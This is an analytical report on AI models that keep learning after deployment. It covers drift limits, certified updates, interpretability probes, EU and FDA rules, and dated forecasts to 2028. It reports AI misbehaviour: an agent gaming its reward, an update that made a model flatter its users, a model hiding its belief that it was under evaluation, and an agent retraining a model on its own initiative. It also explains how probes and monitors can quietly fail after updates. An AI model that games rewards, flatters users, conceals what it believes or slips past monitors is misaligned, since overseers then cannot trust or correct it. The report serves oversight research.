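Separate weights for each team limit the damage from a bad update, but each team's adapter then has to be tested separately. If a vendor has 1,000 teams and each adapter needs a two-week evaluation, one group of evaluators would need about 38 years to test them all once. Testing only a sample is faster, but if ten of the 1,000 adapters have become unsafe and the evaluators test 50 at random, they have about a 60% chance of missing all ten.

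Unlike the other stores, a learned simulator produces forecasts that the operator can check against events within seconds or days. But a falling forecast error is poor evidence that the system is working as intended. The cart with the drifting encoder forecast perfectly and still stopped a metre short of its goal. To catch that, an overseer would have to give the old and new versions the same goal photograph and compare where they stop.

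Deleting a specific piece of knowledge from a model's weights is hard, even when a method seems to work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Where the forgetting generalised, it seemed to work like a backdoor, a hidden switch that changes the model's behaviour when certain material appears, so the knowledge could come back if something disabled the switch.

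### Limits on drift

The Initiative's proposals include a drift bound, which requires the deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Exceeding that distance triggers a new evaluation. In the example of the harmful requests, a limit of 1.5 points above the tested rate would trigger one after about 30 updates, or a little over six days. A tighter limit would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

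The operator has to compare the current model with the version that was tested. If the operator resets the baseline after every update, small changes can add up to any amount of change without being detected. Resetting it after every retest allows the same drift, but more slowly, unless someone also sets a fixed limit on the total change.

What to measure is less obvious. Distance between weights is easy to compute but is a poor measure of how behaviour has changed, because a large change to the weights can leave refusals intact if it avoids the directions those refusals depend on, as SafeAnchor's updates try to do.

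Behaviour on a fixed reference set is a better measure. The operator keeps a set of prompts that never changes, runs every checkpoint on it and compares the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers, as well as whether the top answer is right. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the correct one a probability of 0.95. After an update, it gives that answer 0.55. Its accuracy hasn't changed, because the right answer is still on top. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions is

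0.95 ln(0.95/0.55) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.45) ≈ 0.41

where identical versions would score zero. One more small push could turn the answer over, and the accuracy score would give no warning. When researchers train small language models on one task after another with LoRA adapters, comparisons of this kind can reveal harmful changes that task scores alone hide. The patterns of instability differ from model to model, so a limit that suits one may not suit another.

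A drift limit also can't distinguish damage from improvement. An agent that starts separating customs delays from transport delays will, and should, change its orders on many reference cases. The alarm can only prompt a person to judge whether the new orders are better.

### Updates with a proof attached

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, set out to guarantee in advance that an update can't break something the model already does well. They describe the behaviour to protect with a function *φ*, for which lower is better. In their experiments it was the error rate on an earlier task. They then search for a connected region *T* of possible weights, which includes the current weights, such that

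average *φ*(*θ*′) ≤ *δ* for every *θ*′ in *T*

Here *θ*′ is any setting of the weights in the region, and *δ* is the worst acceptable score. An update that stays inside *T* is safe, whatever data or training method produced it. If an update would leave the region, the method moves it back inside.

In a toy version, a model gives each harmful request a danger score of *w*₁ + *w*₂*l*, where *l* runs from −1 for a very short request to 1 for a very long one. It refuses if the score is at least 0.5. The weights start at (1, 0), so every harmful request scores 1. For other weights, the lowest possible score is *w*₁ − |*w*₂|. The method keeps the weights in a box where *w*₁ is between 0.8 and 1.2 and *w*₂ is between −0.3 and 0.3. Every point in the box is safe, because no harmful request can score below 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If training on user feedback would move the weights to (0.6, 0.2), where very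 short harmful requests score 0.4 and get through, the method instead moves them to the nearest point in the box, (0.8, 0.2), where the lowest score is 0.6.

The box also excludes (0.7, 0.1), which is safe, also with a lowest score of 0.6. Simple shapes leave out some safe points, but finding the largest safe region of any shape is intractable for a real network, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use boxes and similar figures and make them as large as they can. A very small region would be easy to certify but useless, because the model could barely learn. Even a system that rejects every update meets their definition of safety.

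The weights have to stay inside the regions for all earlier tasks at once, so the room for learning shrinks as tasks accumulate. If some data from the old tasks is kept, the method can compute a single region for all of them. The method matched or beat the usual ways of preventing forgetting, which offer no guarantees, at recognizing handwritten digits and small photographs, detecting hate speech, and adapting to several languages.

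These tasks have clear right answers, whereas most of a general assistant's work doesn't. The guarantee also applies to an average, so with *δ* at 2%, all the permitted failures could fall on one kind of request. It is probabilistic too, because the developers estimate the average from a finite sample. A certificate preserves behaviour on the kind of cases that someone chose to protect, even if that behaviour is wrong. The agent that defined "personal information" by a fixed list would have kept its list under such a guarantee, even though the list needed to change.

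### Logs, and parts that never learn

The Initiative also proposes detailed logs of what a model learned from deployment. These would help most after an incident, when investigators need to know whether the fault came from the original training or from later learning. With the logs and old checkpoints, an engineer can retrain the model without a suspicious batch and see whether the fault disappears. The logs would be too long for anyone to read in full. Cursor uses billions of tokens per cycle, and one billion tokens is roughly 750 million words, or 50,000 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The logs also consist of customers' work, which a company may have promised not to keep.

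Another proposal is to separate a model into stable parts that hold its safety behaviour and plastic parts that learn. Several designs, including Engram's, already have a frozen part for other reasons. However, the parts that learn can still counteract a frozen part. An adapter adds *BA* to the frozen table *W*, so if *W* contains a weight of 1 that matters for refusals, the adapter can learn −1 in the same place and cancel it, and inspecting *W* alone would not reveal the change.

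A firmer separation puts the stable part outside the learning model, as a frozen filter that checks the model's actions before it takes them. Training the model can't change the filter, but it may teach the model to produce outputs the filter misses.

### Whether a probe survives an update

Behavioural tests can cover only a sample of the endless possible prompts. The Initiative hopes that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could be more efficient. If researchers knew which 50 internal features implement refusal, for example, they could check those features after every update and perhaps catch a change before it showed in the model's behaviour. The Initiative calls this differential interpretability and admits that mature tools for it don't exist.

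Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives another reason for the growing demand for such tools while explaining why Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Overseers have relied on reading what models write, including their reasoning, but models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This has increased interest in white-box monitors, which inspect a model's internal activity directly, though Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

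Most such monitors are built for a fixed model. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, describes probes that detect in real time when a model is gaming its reward. The simplest kind of probe measures how far the model's activity points in one direction. If that direction is (1, 0) and an episode of cheating produces activity of (1, 0), the probe reads 1, and an alarm set to go off at 0.7 sounds. If later training rotates the model's representation of cheating to (0.6, 0.8), the probe reads 0.6 for the same episode and the alarm stays silent, although the signal inside the model is just as strong.

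Representations can change without any change to the weights. In the experiments with fruits on a grid, a probe trained on prompts with worked demonstrations failed on prompts without them. Shone and Dunlap offer some evidence that representations can also persist. They compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in the models. This early work on differential interpretability suggests that a monitor attached to individual neurons might still work after an update. But these models had gone through only one round of fine-tuning, and hundreds of rounds on live use could change the representations much more.

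Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words also depend on the model they were built for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built from two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe a piece of internal activity in text, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from that text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed that it was being evaluated and didn't say so. That could help with a CodeBot that behaves well only in tests. After an update, though, the tool would still be built from copies of the older model. A sudden rise in reconstruction error would mean that the tool no longer fits, but a low error wouldn't guarantee that the descriptions were still right.

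The natural safeguard for an ordinary probe is to run it on a set of recorded cases with known answers after each update. If the probe begins to miss old cases of cheating, someone retrains it. It could still miss a new trick like Composer's broken tool calls, which wouldn't be among the recorded cases. The operator should also repeat the causal test now and then, because a feature for refusal may still be present after a thousand updates but no longer affect the answer.

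### Watching the system in use

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. Learning after deployment weakens the audit most. It weakens monitoring less, because a monitor examines the current version's behavior rather than the tested version's. Cursor's staff noticed through monitoring that Composer was asking too many questions.

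Many monitors are language models that review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it causes harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make this possible in AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. Many of those properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. So monitoring, the part of oversight that copes best with a changing model, is getting weaker just as companies begin to train on live use. An agent can also learn concepts that its monitor lacks. If the purchasing agent invents a category for "customs delay caused by a missing certificate" and acts on it, a monitor without that category may see only an odd choice of supplier.

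To investigate a harmful action, a company needs the version of the model that took it. If a customer reports the action after 30 days, a product on Composer's five-hour schedule will be 144 versions further on. A company that can train such a model can afford to keep every version, since a year's 1,752 checkpoints, at a terabyte each, would take up less than two petabytes. If a model's fast weights reset at the end of each text, an investigator can't recover them unless the operator saved them or recorded everything the model read, in order, so that the run can be repeated.

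### Rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act partly accounts for systems that change after testing. Its definition of an AI system includes the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Most of its detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or serve as safety parts in regulated products.

Those systems must perform consistently throughout their life. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of systems that continue to learn after sale must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such feedback loops as cycles in which a model's outputs change the distribution of the data it then receives. For example, if a hiring system wrongly marked down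 graduates of one college, few of them would be hired, and the system would receive almost no records of their work that could correct the error.

A substantially modified high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a change to a learning system doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The Act also requires providers to keep monitoring their products after sale, and the Commission's *Recital 155* page gives systems that continue to "learn" as one reason.

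None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Only one of the harmonised standards had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management. Developers therefore have little official guidance on measuring consistent performance in a system that changes.

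The United States applies a version of the same idea to medical devices. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with a device. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application, as long as the device stays within its intended use. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The plan should also specify whether updates happen automatically, and whether every device gets the same update or each hospital gets its own. For instance, the maker of software that finds fractures might plan to retrain it on images from new X-ray machines, on condition that it still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a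 fixed test set.

Both schemes suit a product with one job. They handle new values for existing variables well, because a manufacturer can say in advance which numbers will change and by how much. A manufacturer can't list a category that the system hasn't invented yet, but it could still set limits on the results, as with the 95%, and allow any internal change that keeps the results within those limits.

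The limits are hard to set for a general assistant because it has no single intended use and no test set that covers its work. The EU Act doesn't treat an assistant as high-risk merely because it is general, so the rules on feedback loops and predetermined changes wouldn't normally apply to it or to the purchasing agent. They would apply to a company that built a hiring product on the assistant. That company would have to document in advance how the model will change, and would probably ask its supplier for a frozen version. The FDA's scheme would apply only if the maker sold the assistant for a medical purpose.

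The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and companies can use the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice to comply with it. The Code's rules for models that pose systemic risks come closest to addressing an assistant that learns. Signatories agree to update their risk report to the EU when further training materially changes what a model can do, and in most cases at least every six months for their most capable models. An assistant updated every five hours would go through about 876 versions in six months. The company doesn't have to report on each version unless it has reason to think its earlier assessment no longer holds, and it can know that only if it has been measuring drift.

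The leading laboratories' safety frameworks have used similar triggers. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set a goal of reassessing after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning. OpenAI's 2025 framework also covered incremental updates that brought an unexpectedly large gain in ability. All three companies wrote these rules for models they improve in-house between releases. The rules are broad enough to include training on live use, but the triggers depend on how capable a model has become. A model that learned to give way whenever someone objected to a refusal might be no more capable than before, so the change might not trigger a new assessment.

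## Forecasts to the end of 2028

By December 2026, Cursor was retraining its coding model on live use every few hours, but no company had said publicly that its general assistant learns this way. Several people have forecast when general assistants will do the same, but few gave dates, and most of those dates are still in the future.

### Published forecasts and how they have fared

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors published in April 2025, includes a model called Agent-2 that never finishes training. Starting in January 2027, a month from now, its fictional developer updates its weights every day, using data that the previous day's version produced. The forecast concerns training inside a laboratory, so it could come true even if the weights of every customer's assistant stay fixed.

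The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the lack of such learning a bottleneck. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner with a biologist whose work includes identifying macrophages, a kind of immune cell, on slides. An AI researcher there said that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argues that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small part of their job. He expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but he expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. Cursor's loop fits the first forecast, except that Cursor isn't one of the large laboratories.

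Patel has since shortened his wider forecast. He wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that early in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but that he now expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still held that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. The forecast and this claim can both be true if companies automate AI research without these abilities and the automated researchers then work out how to add them.

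An essay from the same outlet, Dwarkesh Podcast's *the next paradigm*, sets out the case that weight updates may never be necessary. Training a model takes vastly more data than a person needs to learn, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If the model learns well enough within a long session, its weights don't need to be updated. The ARC-AGI-3 results give this limited support: frozen models reached 100% once the harness preserved their history, but a game is much shorter than the six months a new employee may need to become useful.

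Laboratory heads have mostly avoided giving dates. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman said that the model didn't learn continuously in use and that he thought a truly general AI should. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says future versions of Claude could be "continuously improved by Claude itself" and dates this stage "20XX?". At that stage, AI would be developing its successors, which doesn't require learning from customers.

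John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, all outside the largest laboratories, gave a more concrete forecast in September on the podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to 张's Chinese news report on the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, they expect the gap between new models to shrink from three months to a week, then a day, then an hour, at which point they would call continual learning solved.

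A post published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in January 2026 described continual learning at scale as "pretty far by AI timelines" for frontier models. Eleven months later, this still holds for general assistants, although Cursor described its five-hour loop only two months after the post.

The claim of a "continual learning overhang", from about the same time, suggests the opposite. According to this claim, published methods such as Titans and Hope may already be good enough that a laboratory could cause a sudden jump in ability by applying them at full scale. The largest published Hope model had trained on only 100 billion tokens, so nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the claim is right. No product built on either method had appeared by December, which is modest evidence against it.

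Forecasters' record on AI is a reason not to set the numbers too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. But Todd scored predictions of what AI could do, and the forecasts here also depend on whether companies decide that models whose weights keep learning during deployment are worth selling.

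### What pushes towards weight updates, and what holds them back

A model that relies on its context has to reread a customer's history in every session. If the history is 100,000 tokens long and training on a token costs three times as much as reading it, ten training passes would cost as much as reading 3 million tokens, so training would pay for itself after 30 sessions. But companies can store the processed history and reuse it. If that cuts the cost of rereading by 90%, training would take 300 sessions to pay for itself, and much of the history may be out of date by then. Training on the varied examples needed to make the facts usable would increase that number further.

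Cost alone is therefore a weak reason to update weights. Personalisation is a better one, because some of what an employee learns is hard to write down. The purchasing agent could note that customs delays differ from transport delays, but it may need thousands of examples to get a feel for which suppliers' promises to believe. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger thezvi replied to Patel that memory, small adapters and occasional fine-tuning could probably handle learning preferences, though not radical changes. This supports modest weight updates as well as notes.

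Competition pushes in the same direction. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, expects persistent learning to change how hard it is for business customers to switch suppliers. A company can copy its notes to a rival's product, but an adapter trained on a year of its work fits only one model. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) lists continual learning among the forces that could concentrate the industry.

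Forgetting is still the main technical obstacle. O'Neill said in the September conversation that both supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training on a teacher model's outputs) cause it after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves more but adds little new knowledge. Millidge added that a base model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, which is why companies start again with a new one. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, SDFT was otherwise the best method at keeping old skills, but after just three rounds of updates with changed Wikipedia facts, its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

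Serving costs depend on who gets separate weights. If each user had a 200-megabyte adapter, a billion users would need 200 petabytes of storage, which a large company could afford. Speed is the harder problem, because chips work efficiently by passing many users' requests through the same weights at once. One adapter for a firm of 5,000 people is therefore far easier to justify than 5,000 personal ones. Firms also have a privacy reason to want separate adapters, since shared weights could reveal one customer's work to another.

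The need for testing may also discourage companies from letting models learn from the public every week. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model flatter its users, and said that a new reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. That was a single update, and staff had tested it before release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Its chief executive, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), wants laws that require testing, place outside evaluators inside companies and limit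 the speed at which AI can improve itself. None of this bans small updates to a model already on sale, but a company with these priorities seems unlikely to adopt weekly learning from the public next.

Notes and context already meet much of the demand for AI that learns during deployment, so companies will probably keep facts there and train weights for habits and skills. They will probably offer this weight training to business customers first.

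### Will the large assistants learn, and will anyone be ready?

The probabilities here and in the next table are the author's judgement as of 5 December 2026. Only events and publications after that date count. "The assistants" means the general assistants of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| True by 31 December 2028 | Probability | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant changes weights for one person | 25% | The company confirms that ordinary use updates weights or an adapter kept for that person between sessions, and any paying customer can buy this |
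| An assistant changes weights for one person or one organisation | 45% | The same, but the adapter may belong to an organisation |
| An assistant updates its shared weights at least weekly from live use | 15% | The company confirms updates in eight consecutive weeks, each trained partly on the previous month's use |
| A government evaluator publishes a procedure for models that learn after release | 45% | A national AI institute or the EU's AI Office publishes steps for retesting a general model whose weights change in use, and says what triggers a retest |
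| An official body traces a serious incident to learning in the weights after release | 4% | A regulator, court or government investigator names it as a cause of death, serious injury or major damage |
| An official body traces a serious incident to an agent's stored notes | 10% | The same, with notes or memory files as a cause |

The 45% for separate weights depends partly on how fast AI improves. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If an assistant has a 60% chance of gaining separate weights with such an explosion and a 37% chance without one, Erdil's estimate gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.37, or about 42%, and a figure of 50% for Kokotajlo gives about 49%, so their disagreement has little effect on this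 forecast. The 60% isn't higher because AI that capable might also make notes good enough that separate weights aren't needed, or governments might step in. If one of the three companies began a paid pilot of adapters that update themselves, the estimate should rise to about 70%. If Engram's pilot with Microsoft ended without a product, 35% would be more reasonable.

The forecast for personal adapters is lower because of serving costs. A listed price for storing a customer's trained memory, or a privacy policy that mentions weights trained for one account, would suggest that this is changing.

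Weekly updates to shared weights are less likely still, since one bad update would reach everyone and outside evaluators couldn't keep up. Programming tools are a different matter because the feedback is clearer. The chance that one of the three companies retrains a separate coding model weekly on live use by the same date is about 40%, under the same test. For a general assistant, the sign to watch is backward transfer, which *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses to measure forgetting:

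BWT = average over earlier tasks *k* of [*R*(*K*, *k*) − *R*(*k*, *k*)]

*R*(*i*, *k*) is accuracy on task *k* after training on task *i*, and *K* is the last task. If a model scores 60% on tool use and 70% on finance just after learning each, and 57% and 69% after the last task, its backward transfer is (−3 − 1)/2, or −2 percentage points. The 15% forecast should double if a published result shows backward transfer within a point of zero after several hundred updates to a frontier model, with refusals among the tasks.

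Government evaluators have a reason to write a procedure before they need one, because agents with memory already change after testing. But they also have much other work, and a general warning about learning systems wouldn't meet the forecast's criterion. If a draft is published for consultation, the estimate should rise to 75%. If an assistant that is updated weekly is deployed and no draft follows within a few months, the estimate should fall, because evaluators would not have made this a priority even with a live case.

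The 4% estimate for a serious incident traced to weights is the product of three rough guesses: perhaps a 30% chance that one occurs, a 40% chance that investigators can separate later learning from the original training, and a 35% chance that they publish before the deadline. Stored notes get a higher figure because far more agents have them and an investigator can read them. Less obviously, an agent could cause an incident by retraining a model on its own initiative. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a coding agent that did this during routine software maintenance in a controlled experiment. A similar event at a real company should double the 4% estimate, even if it did no harm.

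### Goals and oversight, system by system

Some of these forecasts depend on someone running a particular test. If nobody publishes one by the deadline, that forecast is void.

| System | Goals | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with frozen weights | 85%: the latest models from the three companies show no lasting drift under ordinary pressure in the simulated-fund test | 65%: a government evaluator reports that the best models' reasoning is harder to monitor than in 2026 |
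| In-context learner | 50%: an experiment shows a leading model splitting a category in its context, then misapplying an older instruction in at least a fifth of new cases, as human judges see it | 15%: one of the three companies lets customers read and edit everything its agent retains, including private reasoning |
| Continual-learning agent | 75%: a developer reports that live training made its agent chase a score at users' expense or refuse fewer harmful requests | 25%: a developer publishes a limit on drift from an externally tested version and a rule for retesting when a model exceeds it |
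| Model-based reinforcement learning | 15%: researchers report a physical robot pursuing the wrong goal because its encoder changed after the goal was stored | 30%: a robot on general sale updates its dynamics model in use, with no person approving each update |
| AI for science | 50%: a peer-reviewed paper reports a result from a system that changed its own research objective without a person's approval | 70%: in a blind check of at least 100 interpretive statements by a research agent, scientists judge at least 80% accurate |

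Frozen models will probably keep their assigned goals, since the newer ones already passed the original fund test. A failure under plain pressure in any 2027 model would be surprising and should lower this estimate to about 60%. Oversight will probably get harder (65%) because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. That estimate would be too high if a company gave up some performance to keep its model's reasoning readable and its rivals followed.

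The experiment for in-context learners is cheap, but nobody seems to have run it well. A company could give an agent a rule about "delay", let it discover customs and transport delays from records, and see how it applies the rule to new suppliers. The estimate is no higher than 50% because a strong model may ask what the rule was meant to cover. If models routinely ask such questions before acting, the estimate should fall to 30%. The oversight forecast is low because companies hide reasoning partly to stop rivals from training on it, and customers who edited it might break the agent. An option to inspect the summaries made by compaction would be a first step toward customer access.

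Goals are least secure in continual-learning agents. Composer learned two ways to game its reward in the period Cursor described, and any company that copies the method will also have an imperfect reward. The main doubt is whether companies will keep reporting such failures. If Cursor and others kept training but published none for a year, the estimate should fall to 60%, though the lack of reports would be weak evidence that the agents weren't gaming their rewards. A published drift limit would help outsiders, but it would commit a company to slowing down when a model exceeds it. Business customers might get companies to publish one by asking for it in their contracts.

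The first estimate is low because current robot designs mostly guard against a changed encoder giving the robot a wrong goal. It should rise if developers start selling robots whose encoders keep learning for months. Developers have a stronger commercial reason to allow unsupervised updates to the dynamics model, because a robot that adapts to a wet floor by itself doesn't need an engineer to visit. A warranty or safety certificate that covers a robot whose weights change in use would be the sign to look for.

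Research systems already propose their own intermediate goals, and SAGA can revise its main one. The first forecast may still fail because scientists usually want to approve a change of direction, and journals may want them to. If a major journal required that approval, the estimate should fall from 50% to 30%. The accuracy forecast is more optimistic because Kosmos scored its 57.9% on interpretation in 2025, and language models have improved greatly since. A system that passed the test could still get up to one interpretation in five wrong. Passing could even weaken oversight if scientists responded by checking fewer interpretations, so a drop in the share of claims that laboratories verify before the next experiment would be a bad sign even if accuracy rose.
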